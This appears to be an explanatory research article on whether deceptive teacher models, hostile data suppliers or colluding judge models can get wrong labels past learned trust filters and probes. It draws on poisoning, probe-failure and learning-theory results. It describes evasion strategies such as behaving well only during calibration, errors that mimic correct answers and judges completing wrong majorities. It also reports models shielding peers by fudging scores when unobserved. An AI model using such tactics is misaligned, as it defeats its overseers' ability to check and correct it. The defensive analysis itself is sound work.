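# Can an adversarial overseer or data supplier game learned trust filters?

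## What is a learned trust filter, and who might try to fool it?

A learned trust filter is a model that scores labels for reliability, so that developers can train or oversee an AI system using only the labels that score well. A label is any answer that a training process treats as correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, the best move in a chess position, or a judgment that one chatbot reply is better than another. Developers use these filters because they need far more labels than trusted people can check. The questions are whether an adversary can make wrong labels score well, and how much of the data or how many of the participants the adversary can control before the filter stops being useful.

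Checking is expensive partly because few people can tell a right answer from a wrong one where models approach or pass human skill. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) addresses that case by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, with a filter to drop the weaker model's mistakes. Elsewhere the obstacle is volume. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes projects for OpenAI that can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom only review the others' work. The reviewers look for colleagues who secretly use a chatbot to do their rating work, and employers have dismissed several people for doing so.

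### From label to student

In the filter designed by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a weak teacher (a less capable model whose labels train a more capable student) answers questions that have no answer key. Its answer ŷ to a question x is the label. A feature extractor g turns the pair into a list of numbers, which in this design are the teacher's internal activations at the answer's last token. A small neural network τ then maps those numbers to a trust score between 0 and 1, t = τ(g(x, ŷ)), which estimates the probability that the label is correct. The network learned this mapping beforehand from the teacher's attempts at other questions. A program could mark those attempts right or wrong because the answers were known.

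Next comes the threshold. A developer can simply keep the n labels with the highest scores, or can set a cut-off θ with the help of a small calibration set, which is a sample from the target questions with verified answers. For each candidate θ, the developer counts the calibration labels that score at least θ, n(θ) of them, and finds the share that are wrong, r(θ). A safety margin for small samples gives an upper bound on the error rate:

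U(θ) = r(θ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n(θ) )

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. It implies that the real error rate at a fixed threshold exceeds U(θ) with probability at most δ. The developer picks the most inclusive threshold at which U(θ) stays below a tolerated rate. Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee somewhat, but a stricter version corrects for that. With a tolerated rate of 10 per cent, Uzunoğlu and colleagues got a threshold of 0.895, which kept 16.1 per cent of the pool for training the student.

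The usual measure of how well a filter works is purity, the fraction of retained labels that are correct. Without an adversary, purity can be high enough that students trained on filtered labels perform nearly as well as students trained on true answers. But the bound above holds only for labels from the same distribution as the calibration set. An honest teacher will probably make much the same mistakes on the calibration set as on the labels being filtered, but an adversary has no reason to keep its mistakes consistent across the two.

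### Kinds of filter

The filters that need the least computation use the teacher's confidence, measured either as the probability the teacher assigned to its own answer, adjusted for length, or as a number it gives when prompted. Both measures let confident mistakes through. Agreement filters keep a label when two independent teachers give the same answer. Peer prediction is a related but more elaborate method that rewards a model for answers that help predict what others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models with the aim of resisting deception by strong ones.

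The network τ is a trained correctness predictor that takes activations as input. Reward models, which learn to grade text, are similar but take the finished answer as input.

Reputation weights apply to sources rather than to single labels. The classical method (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates each annotator's error rate from how annotators agree and disagree, without an answer key, and then gives the more reliable annotators more weight. Li and Cai (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this method depends on conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is known, one annotator's error carries no information about another's. A panel of judges, usually several language models, votes on each label, and the hope that nine judges will be much better than one depends on the same assumption.

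These designs therefore have different weaknesses. Confidence and activations are useful evidence as long as the teacher does not shape them to mislead, while agreement, reputation and votes are useful as long as the participants make errors independently.

### Three adversaries

Most research on bad labels studies random noise rather than adversaries. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that an adversary in a poisoning attack has a budget and chooses which examples to corrupt, whereas noise has no budget and a random process determines which examples can be corrupted. The paper also distinguishes corrupting only the label from corrupting the whole example, including the input. Corrupting the whole example gives the adversary considerably more power.

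These categories can blur in practice. One contractor, who had rated outputs for various AI companies, admitted to Cox that they chose at random on some tasks and deliberately chose the worst output on others to sabotage the training. The random choices are noise, while the deliberate ones are hostile. But if the platform assigns the tasks, the saboteur cannot pick which examples to corrupt. The deliberate choices are then closer to what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise than to poisoning proper. In that kind of noise, chance determines which examples the adversary can corrupt, and the adversary chooses their labels.

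A deceptive teacher is a model that gives wrong answers it could have got right. Unlike a weak teacher's errors, its errors need not fall on hard questions, come with low confidence, or resemble those it made while the developer was building the filter.

A hostile data supplier may be a person, a firm or a website. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), published shortly after Poison Fountain launched, describes an organised attempt to supply corrupted data. The project offers website owners links to the data, reportedly computer code with logic errors, for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Such a supplier writes both the input and the label. It was unclear at the time whether the companies could easily sift the material out.

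Colluding models are judges or teachers that coordinate while the overseer assumes their errors are independent. They may not need a plan or even messages to do this. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested would act to protect another model without being told to, sometimes by introducing deliberate errors. Fortune (2026) reported that a model in the role of critic sometimes fudged its peers' scores when it appeared to be unobserved.

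The three differ in what they can control. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats control of training data, of labels and of the model itself as separate capabilities, and a trust filter creates further ones.

| Adversary | Labels | Inputs | Features the filter reads | Calibration data | Number of identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive teacher | All that it produces | Usually none, since the overseer sets the questions | Its stated confidence, perhaps its activations | Its own answers there, but not the answer key | Usually one |
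| Hostile data supplier | All that it submits | Often all, since it may write whole examples | Whatever the filter computes from its text | Only if the overseer draws some from its data | As many accounts as it can open |
| Colluding models | Their votes or scores on other models' labels | Usually none | Agreement, where the filter relies on it | Only if a consensus of models replaces the answer key | The seats they hold on a panel |

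Calibration data need the most protection. If wrong labels in the calibration set are mistaken for correct ones, r(θ) comes out too low, the threshold drops, and the filter lets through more errors from everyone, including the adversary.

A filter that scores sources is in practice scoring accounts, so it matters how many accounts one person can control. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documented a black market in accounts on data-labelling platforms, most often Outlier, which is owned by the labelling company Scale AI. One trader claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work, and another complained that the platform had blocked 40. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. These traders want wages rather than sabotage, but a saboteur could buy accounts in the same market.

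Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about it, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, with grey-box attackers in between. An attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. The reviewers in Cox's account must therefore not tell the people they review why they suspect them of using AI, since that would make the next case easier to hide. Such secrecy helps against a contractor, but it is harder to rely on against a teacher whose own activations are the filter's input. A defence that works only while it stays secret is also a weak basis for a claim about what fraction of adversaries a system can tolerate.

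### Acceptance and harm

Gaming a filter means getting it to accept corrupted labels, and the natural measure is the share of an adversary's wrong labels that pass. Harm depends on what the student does after training on the accepted labels. An adversary can therefore get many wrong labels accepted and cause little harm, or get only a few accepted and cause a lot.

Li and Cai give the clearest account of how a filter might be fooled often with little harm to the student. For squared loss and the simplest kind of linear student, they show that the student's error equals the error it would make with perfect labels plus the part of the label error that it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Their analysis includes no adversary, and a large neural network is not a linear student.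 Still, it follows that one filter could pass many wrong labels that barely affect the student while another passes a few that the student learns in full, and ranking the two filters by purity would favour the worse one. Li and Cai also prove that a developer needs some clean labels to tell which case applies, however much unlabelled data is available.

Anand (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files can be enough to mislead a large language model. A filter that stopped 99 per cent of 29,000 such files would still let 290 through.

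NIST separates attacks on availability, which disrupt a system for its users generally, from attacks on integrity, which push it towards errors the attacker chooses. Integrity attacks include targeted poisoning, which is aimed at a few particular cases, and backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a particular cue is present. The distinction matters because average test accuracy will show a general decline but may not reveal a backdoor at all.

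Cox's saboteur doubted that the bad ratings did much harm, because hundreds of other people rate the same material. That guess leaves open how many of the bad ratings got through.

### A fraction of what?

The adversarial fraction is the share of examples, sources or judges that an adversary controls. A figure such as 10 per cent means little unless the reader knows which of the three it refers to.

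When counting the adversarial fraction of examples, it also matters whether one counts before or after the filter. Let ε be the adversarial fraction of the pool, a the share of adversarial labels that the filter accepts, and ρ the share of the whole pool that it keeps. The adversarial fraction of the student's training set is then εa/ρ. Suppose an adversary supplied 100 labels in a pool of 10,000, all 100 of them wrong, and the filter keeps 16.1 per cent of the pool, or 1,610 labels. If the adversary's labels pass at the same rate as the rest, the fraction stays at 1 per cent. If all 100 pass, it rises about sixfold, to 6.2 per cent, and a stricter filter could raise it further. Measuring the purity of the retained labels might not reveal this. With a tolerated error rate of 10 per cent, 161 of them may be wrong, which leaves room for the adversary's 100 as long as there are no more than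 61 honest errors. The fraction after filtering is also the one to compare with the student's breakdown point, the adversarial fraction beyond which no bound on its error holds.

Converting a fraction of sources into a fraction of examples requires knowing how much each source contributes. One hostile account among ten thousand is 0.01 per cent of the sources, but it could label 1 per cent of the examples. One person can also hold many accounts. At the rate the trader described to AlgorithmWatch, one person would have 300 accounts in a month, and would look like 3 per cent of the workforce in a project with ten thousand accounts.

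Language-model judges can make the same errors, so a panel's votes are not necessarily independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025, on how pairs of sentences relate logically. It compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators on each of 1,000 items. The number of effectively independent votes among k judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or by the method of Dawid and Skene, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared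 errors.

Kohli's judges were all honest, as far as anyone knows. If a minority were dishonest, their share of the panel would understate the danger. Two colluding judges on a panel of nine hold only 22 per cent of the votes, but they can complete a majority for a wrong answer whenever three honest judges already favour it. Correlated errors make such cases common.

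## Does a filter trained on honest mistakes catch deliberate ones?

An adversary's share of the student's training set depends on how often its wrong labels pass the filter. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how well their filter separates right answers from wrong ones when the teacher is trying to be right. None of their experiments, including those in the appendices, has a teacher that errs on purpose, so they did not measure how often deliberate errors pass. Other researchers have tested similar classifiers on models that deliberately give false answers, with mixed results.

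### Results with an honest teacher

The filter uses activations from the last layer of the teacher's network. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried it on multiple-choice general knowledge questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. For general knowledge, they trained it on one large test, MMLU, and then used it to score the teacher's answers to five other tests. For chess, the labelled and target puzzles came from the same collection.

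The table gives each filter's purity and AUC. AUC is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen correct label a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The number in each teacher's name is its parameter count in billions.

| Domain | Teacher | AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, average of five tests | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
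| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Easier competition mathematics (MATH) | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The results behind the general-knowledge average vary widely. The ranking was perfect on one elementary science test, but on questions about social situations the AUC was 0.76, and it fell to 0.69 with a different teacher.

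The team trained larger models on the retained labels and compared them with the same models trained on as many true answers. For general knowledge, the filtered labels produced between 93 and 114 per cent of the improvement that true answers produced. Of the eight student models, one did significantly better than its counterpart, two did significantly worse, and five were too close to tell apart. In mathematics, the filtered labels produced around 90 per cent of the improvement. In the clearest case, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned from 500 answers by the much smaller Gemma teacher and scored 51.1 per cent on a mathematics test, against 51.7 with true answers and 45.8 with no extra training. When the team picked the teacher's answers without a filter, the student scored 43.0, which is worse than with no extra training.

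The chess results were less even. Four of the eight students beat their counterparts trained on the official answers, but two OLMo students fell far behind theirs, scoring about 41 per cent against 53 and 55.

In the general-knowledge tests, the team used the answer key to count how many labels the teacher had got right, then kept that many, up to 2,000. They did not use the key to choose which labels to keep, but a developer without one would have to set the number some other way.

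On Omni-MATH, nearly a third of the retained labels were wrong, and the students still got more than 90 per cent of the benefit of true answers. The same share of wrong labels from a saboteur could do more harm, because an honest teacher's near misses can still be useful to a student. Some of the labels counted as wrong in these experiments are not even bad. In chess, the program Stockfish often rated the retained "wrong" move above the official solution, and when the team replaced these moves with the official ones, the students got slightly worse.

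Part of the filter's success also comes from avoiding hard problems. On Omni-MATH it kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems and 14 of the 890 in the hardest band. Avoiding hard problems is sensible when mistakes cluster there, as an honest teacher's do, but it offers no protection against a teacher that gets easy problems wrong on purpose.

What the filter learns also depends on the format of the task. A filter trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.556 when scoring multiple-choice answers, compared with 0.921 for one trained on a different multiple-choice test. So the filter detects whatever accompanied correctness in its training examples rather than a general mark of correctness in the activations, and all the mistakes in those examples were honest.

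### What the calibration bound promises

The bound U(θ) adds a safety margin to the error rate measured on the calibration labels. Suppose 500 calibration labels score above some threshold and 20 of them, or 4 per cent, are wrong. With δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 20 / 1000), about 5.5 percentage points, so the bound is about 9.5 per cent and more than half of it is margin. Four times as many calibration labels at the same error rate would halve the margin and lower the bound to about 6.7 per cent.

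The strict version of the rule, which corrects for the developer having tried many thresholds, was unusable in the chess experiment. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had 3,000 calibration labels and treated every score as a candidate threshold, which means dividing δ by 3,000. About 474 calibration labels lay above the threshold they eventually chose. With that many labels, the corrected margin alone is 10.4 percentage points, more than the 10 per cent error rate they were willing to tolerate. No threshold met the target, and the lowest corrected bound was about 15 per cent. They therefore used the uncorrected rule, and the error rate on held-out labels stayed below 10 per cent. They suggest either trying only a hundred or so thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one part of the calibration data and computing the bound on another.

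Neither repair helps if the later labels come from a different distribution than the calibration labels, and a strategic supplier can make that happen. It can submit good labels during calibration and bad ones afterwards, or it can make its errors on kinds of questions that the calibration set does not cover.

A mismatch between a teacher's training data and the pool it labels can do damage even when nobody intends it. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied cases where a minority group's share of the examples can differ between the two. Their example is a classifier that sees most cows in pastures and has to handle the few that are elsewhere. When the two shares are equal, a student with enough of the teacher's labels always ends up better than the teacher. When they differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited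 labels, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. These results are theorems about a simplified regression model, though experiments on image classifiers were consistent with them. An adversarial supplier could therefore spoil the student's training just by skewing which questions enter the pool, without writing any wrong labels, because the teacher would make the errors. Liu and colleagues found that retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about is a partial remedy, but this is itself a confidence filter.

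### How filtering changes the adversary's share

If an adversary supplies a fraction ε of the pool and its labels pass at rate a, its share of the training set is εa/ρ, where ρ is the share of the pool that the filter keeps. But ρ itself depends on a. Suppose that all of the adversary's labels are corrupted and that honest labels, right and wrong together, pass at rate h. Then ρ = εa + (1 − ε)h, and the adversarial fraction after filtering is

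ε′ = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)h)

A little rearranging gives

ε′ / (1 − ε′) = (a / h) × ε / (1 − ε)

so the filter multiplies the odds that a label is adversarial by a/h. It reduces the adversary's share only if a is below h, which means that corrupted labels must pass less often than the average honest label.

With ε = 1 per cent, a = 1 and h = 16.1 per cent, the fraction rises to about 5.9 per cent. The same adversary reached 6.2 per cent in the earlier example because that filter kept a fixed number of labels, so each corrupted label pushed out an honest one. With a fixed threshold, corrupted labels are added without displacing honest ones. Making the filter stricter, the natural response to honest error, increases the adversary's share here. If only 1 per cent of honest labels passed and all the corrupted ones still did, the adversary would supply half of the training set.

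This is enough to break the calibration bound if the adversary stays out of the calibration set. At the threshold with 4 per cent errors, the error rate was supposed to stay below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But if the adversary has 1 per cent of the pool, corrupted labels make up 5.9 per cent of what the filter keeps, and 4 per cent of the rest is wrong, so the total error rate is about 9.7 per cent. If the developer had drawn the calibration labels at random from the finished pool, they would have included the adversary's labels, and the measured error rate would have risen accordingly.

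How often a filter passes deliberate errors depends on whether they look to it like honest mistakes or correct answers. Suppose an honest teacher labels 30 per cent of the pool correctly, the filter keeps 16.1 per cent of the pool, and 95 per cent of what it keeps is correct. Then correct labels pass about 51 per cent of the time and honest mistakes about 1.2 per cent. If deliberate errors make up 1 per cent of the pool and look like honest mistakes, they shrink to 0.07 per cent of the training set. If they look like correct answers, they grow to 3.1 per cent. Imitating correct answers is enough to increase the adversary's share, because correct answers pass much more often than the average answer.

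### Why activations reveal honest mistakes

A model that gives a wrong answer often has the right one somewhere in its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that simple probes could recover the correct result of a sum with over 90 per cent accuracy, including when the model wrote something else. The paper does not rule out that the probes did some of the arithmetic themselves from the numbers in the question. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate. A probe on the last layer still found the right one 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

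A trust filter can use this in at least two ways. It may detect a conflict between the answer the teacher wrote and the answer its activations favour, or signs that the teacher was unsure. Both accompany honest mistakes. In the chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the AUC was 0.96 when the filter read the activations at the end of the teacher's answer, but only 0.74 at the end of the question. This fits the conflict explanation, since the activations can't conflict with an answer the teacher hasn't written yet, but doesn't prove it.

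Whether the filter detects conflict or doubt hardly matters for an honest teacher, but it matters a lot for a deceptive one, which could have given the right answer. A filter that detects conflict should easily catch a deliberate error, but one that detects doubt may score a deliberate error on an easy question as highly as a correct answer, because the teacher isn't unsure. Training on honest mistakes cannot show which of the two the filter has learned, since doubt and conflict tend to occur together in those mistakes.

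### Tests on deliberate falsehoods

The best evidence that such a filter could work comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 models. They then trained probes to recognise true statements using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on Bob's.

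The probes mostly kept tracking the truth. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. It recovered 75 per cent on those of Bob's questions that were harder than any in the probe's training set. A separate detector flagged Bob's answers with an AUC of 0.95 by looking only for activations unlike those on Alice's easy questions. It needed no examples of wrong answers.

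These models had learned to be wrong, but their training didn't reward hiding it. The probes generalised best in the middle of the network, while in later layers they sometimes followed what the model was going to say instead of what was true. Uzunoğlu and colleagues read the last layer because it did best on honest mistakes. Their measurements suggest that using a middle layer would reduce performance only slightly, since in chess layer 13 of 28 gave an AUC of 0.93, against 0.96 for the last layer. It is untested whether this change would help the filter catch deliberate errors, but the results of Mallen and colleagues are a reason to try it.

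*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a last-layer probe can go wrong. In the paper's experiment, a model plays a game in which it sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe learns to read the true bit from conversations with allies, where the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so the probe's training data cannot distinguish the two. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite. One model, a Gemma with 9 billion parameters, had learned from rewards to lie to the rival every time. On its lies the probe had an AUC of 0.006, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of conversations with different true bits the wrong way round.

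The information was still in the same activations, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as its label in each, scored 1.000 on them. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison is not quite fair. It may also have been reading a copy of the secret bit, which the prompt states outright. The game is far simpler than labelling mathematics problems. Unlike the ally probe, a trust filter is trained on some wrong answers, but those answers are all sincere. The filter therefore has no examples that separate "this is correct" from "the teacher meant to write this and had no doubts about it".

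Another of Jayabahu's results is more worrying, because a developer who tested only on honest behaviour could not have told a good probe from an inverted one. For one version of the prompt, two probes both had perfect accuracy on held-out truthful conversations. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The failure is not universal, though. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained last-layer probes on the ordinary behaviour of three models using software tools, then tested them under three kinds of attack in which an outsider interferes with the model's instructions or tools. For the largest model, the AUC was 0.695 with no attack, 0.702 and 0.731 under two of the attacks, and 0.431 under the third, which they call system override. Simple measures of the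 model's uncertainty stayed between 0.73 and 0.76 under that attack. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found activations more useful than confidence on honest mistakes, but that ranking evidently does not hold everywhere. The probes in this study were weaker to begin with, however, perhaps partly because they read the model's state before it acted.

Probes detect lies better when their training set includes them. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) detected deliberate falsehoods reliably after training on a very large labelled collection of them. However, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) found that probes largely miss a model that has rationalised its wrong output. One could apply this approach to a trust filter by telling the teacher to answer some questions wrongly and adding those answers to the filter's training set as errors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues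 did not try this, and it would help only as far as errors made on instruction resemble those of a teacher that deceives for its own reasons.

Training can also shift a teacher's internal signals, even when nobody is training against the probe, so a filter that worked on one version of the teacher may not work on the next. An adversary that helped make the teacher had some control over the features the filter uses.

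### A chain with a corrupted first link

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also had each student teach the next. In chess, they started with the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) and worked up to one with 14 billion, filtering the labels at every step. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles the larger students solved.

| Source of labels | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
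| Smallest teacher, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Smallest teacher, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain of teachers, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Chain of teachers, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Official answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The filtered chain did best at every size. Honest errors evidently did not accumulate from one model to the next, or at least the gains outweighed them.

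No one in this experiment tried a deceptive first teacher, so the effects of one can only be inferred. The developer fits a new filter for each new teacher, using labelled puzzles. If the corruption shows up on those puzzles, the filter may learn to recognize it. But suppose the first teacher gives wrong answers only to one kind of question, which the labelled data do not contain, and the filter passes them. The student learns these answers as correct. When it becomes the teacher, it repeats them without deceiving anyone, and its activations may hold no better answer for the next filter to find. The deliberate error would then have become an honest one that the teacher makes confidently, which is the hardest kind to detect.

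The adversary's share of the training set could stay the same from link to link. If the false answers affect 1 per cent of the questions, always pass the filter, and don't spread to other questions, they make up 5.9 per cent of the training set at every link. If a student extended the error to 2 per cent of the questions, false answers would make up about 11 per cent of the next student's training set.

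Theory gives some support to the idea that corruption would persist. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student's error differs from its teacher's by at most C√d, where d measures how much the two disagree and C is a constant. The student can therefore be much better than its teacher only if the two disagree substantially, but training pushes the student to agree. A similar bound applies to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The student's and teacher's calibration errors differ by at most 2√(1 − e^(−d)) on a scale from 0 to 2, so if d is 0.01 they are within 0.2 of each other. An overconfident teacher will tend to produce an overconfident student, which would make any later filter that relies on confidence less reliable.

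However, these bounds apply to averages over all questions when the student is trained on all of the teacher's labels, so they do not show that a particular planted error would survive. Earlier training may also keep a strong student from adopting some false answers. That defence is likely to be weakest on subjects the earlier training did not cover, and it would not stop traits that a teacher passes on through harmless-looking data.

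### Taking the features out of the teacher's hands

A good reply to much of this is that a separate model can supply the filter's features by reading the question and the answer. The teacher can then influence those features only through the answer it writes.

Filtering labels with a public reward model instead of the teacher's activations gave somewhat lower accuracy in the general-knowledge tests of Uzunoğlu and colleagues. They tried several reward models and used the best for each test. The smallest OLMo student averaged 46.1 per cent with labels chosen this way and 50.5 per cent with labels chosen from the activations, while for the largest Qwen student the gap was only one point, 86.1 against 87.1. On one science test, a student trained on the reward model's choices scored lower than it did with no training. In mathematics, a specialised reward model with 72 billion parameters did about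 as well as the activations. One student scored 23.3 per cent with the reward model and 22.0 with the activations, and another scored 27.5 and 27.9.

So the loss can be small if the outside model is good enough, but that model was about 42 times the size of the smaller teacher it judged. A developer worried about deception by its most capable model has no larger trusted model to judge it. The developer would have to rely on checking being easier than answering, which is more plausible for a proof or a chess move than for deciding which essay is better.

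A hostile data supplier is a different matter, because the developer's own network already computes the features. What the supplier controls is the data. Zou and Xia (2026), in *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, analyse filters of this type for data that combine images, text or sound. An existing method called FINE finds the main direction in which the examples of a class point, in the network's internal representation, and keeps those that line up with it. For two classes, the average gap between the scores of correct and mislabelled examples is

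Δ = (1 − τ) sin²θ / √((1 − τ)² + 4τ cos²θ)

where θ is the angle between the classes and τ is the ratio of mislabelled to correct examples within the class. At an angle of 60 degrees, the gap is 0.75 with no mislabelled examples, 0.43 when there is one for every two correct ones, and 0.08 when there are nine for every ten. At τ = 1 it is zero.

Zou and Xia propose an improved filter whose gap is wider in theory. But their analysis assumes that whether a label gets corrupted depends only on the true class, and that most labels in each class are correct. A supplier who corrupts labels deliberately may violate either assumption. For example, a rare class might have only 80 correct examples in a pool of 10,000. An adversary who supplies 1 per cent of the pool could put all 100 of its examples in that class, outnumbering the correct ones, and the filter might then treat the corrupted examples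 as the standard for the class.

Separately checked data avoid this problem because they do not depend on what most labels look like. If someone trusted checks a random sample of the labels that passed, and the sample is drawn after the supplier has submitted everything, it comes from the same distribution as the rest and the calibration bound applies again. With 500 labels checked and 4 per cent wrong, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 9.5 per cent of the retained labels are wrong, whoever supplied them. The bound does not show where those errors are, and an adversary may need far fewer than 9.5 per cent if it can put them all in one place.

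## What fraction of corrupted data can any learning method survive?

An adversary who can put all its false labels in one place can force some error on any student, however the developer filters the data. The amount of error depends on what fraction of the data the adversary controls and what it may do with that fraction. Learning theorists have calculated this amount exactly for several cases, mostly with simple counting arguments.

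### Breakdown point and error floor

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of adversarial data that can make its error arbitrarily large. Suppose 101 people estimate how many minutes a task takes, and the honest ones all answer between 20 and 40. If one person answers a billion, the mean rises to almost ten million. One person can move the mean to any value this way, however large the sample. The median, which is the 51st value in order, tolerates many more bad values. If 50 people answer a billion, the 51st value is still an honest answer, so it is at most 40. Moving the median out of the honest range takes 51 dishonest answers, just over half.

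An adversary can shift the median without reaching its breakdown point. Suppose the honest answers follow a normal distribution and an adversary adds very high answers until they make up 10 per cent of the total. The median then sits about 0.14 standard deviations too high. At 40 per cent the shift is 0.97 standard deviations. Collecting more answers does not reduce this error, called an error floor, as long as the adversary keeps its share.

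An adversary that can also remove honest answers does more damage. If it replaces the lowest 10 per cent of the answers with very high ones, the median shifts by 0.25 standard deviations instead of 0.14.

The error rate of a model that answers yes or no cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the natural equivalent of breakdown is the fraction of corrupted data at which an adversary can make the model no better than a coin toss.

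### What the adversary may change

A contamination model states what an adversary may change, how much of it, and what it knows when it does so. In the mildest one, chance flips each label with the same probability ε, which must be below one half. A rater who answers at random on a fifth of all yes-or-no tasks gets about 10 per cent of the labels wrong in this way. Such flips leave no error floor, and Diochnos gives the reason in one formula. A rule whose true error rate is r disagrees with the flipped labels at the rate

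ε + r(1 − 2ε)

When ε is 10 per cent, a perfect rule disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels and a rule with a true error of 5 per cent disagrees with 14 per cent. When ε is 40 per cent, they disagree with 40 and 41 per cent. The perfect rule looks better in both cases, but telling the two rules apart takes many more labels when ε is 40 per cent. The number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 at 10 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent.

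In malicious classification noise, the kind that fits Cox's saboteur, the examples are still picked at random and the adversary can choose only their labels. Diochnos shows that this noise takes no more data to overcome than random flips do, provided the correct rule is among those the learner considers. On average, the adversary controls fewer than half of the labels for each question, so most labels for every question remain correct. Assigning tasks at random is therefore a defence. Letting raters skip tasks weakens it, because a saboteur can then save its effort for the questions it cares about.

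Huber contamination, which takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber, lets the adversary write whole examples. If honest examples come from a distribution D, the learner receives examples from

(1 − ε)D + εE

where E is any distribution the adversary likes. The adversary must settle on E before it sees the honest sample. A website that feeds corrupted code to crawlers, as Poison Fountain encourages, is in roughly this position.

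Under malicious noise, a model that goes back to Leslie Valiant, examples arrive one at a time. Each is honest with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the adversary may replace both the input and the label, knowing everything that came before. This describes a labelling firm that supplies a fixed share of the data and can watch the rest come in. The extra knowledge helps the adversary little. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) proved that malicious noise is equivalent to Huber contamination if the learner can collect somewhat more data. Both are also equivalent to data poisoning in which the adversary inspects all the honest examples and then adds its own.

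Nasty noise allows a still stronger adversary, who sees the complete honest sample, picks about a fraction ε of the examples, and replaces them with anything (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002, *PAC learning with nasty noise*). An insider who can edit a finished dataset has this power.

A deceptive teacher fits a variant called nasty classification noise, in which the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt but can change only their labels. The teacher writes every label, so nothing in the set-up limits ε, the share of its answers that it falsifies.

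### Two worlds that produce the same data

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that malicious noise sets a lower limit on the error any learner can achieve. Their proof describes two worlds that no learner can tell apart. Diochnos's simpler version goes as follows.

Suppose the data consist of two yes-or-no questions, u and v, each of which recurs many times. A fraction p of the honest examples are v and the rest are u. The right answer to u is yes in both worlds. The right answer to v is yes in the first world and no in the second. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it submits v with the wrong answer for the world it is in. The learner then receives

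- u with the answer yes, at the rate (1 − ε)(1 − p)
- v with the true answer, at the rate (1 − ε)p
- v with the false answer, at the rate ε

The last two rates are equal if (1 − ε)p = ε, which means that

p = ε / (1 − ε)

For this value of p, v is labeled yes and no equally often in both worlds, and the examples of u are also the same, so the learner cannot tell which world it is in. If it predicts yes for v, it gets every v wrong in the second world, and if it predicts no, it gets every v wrong in the first. Either way, its error rate is ε/(1 − ε) in one of the worlds.

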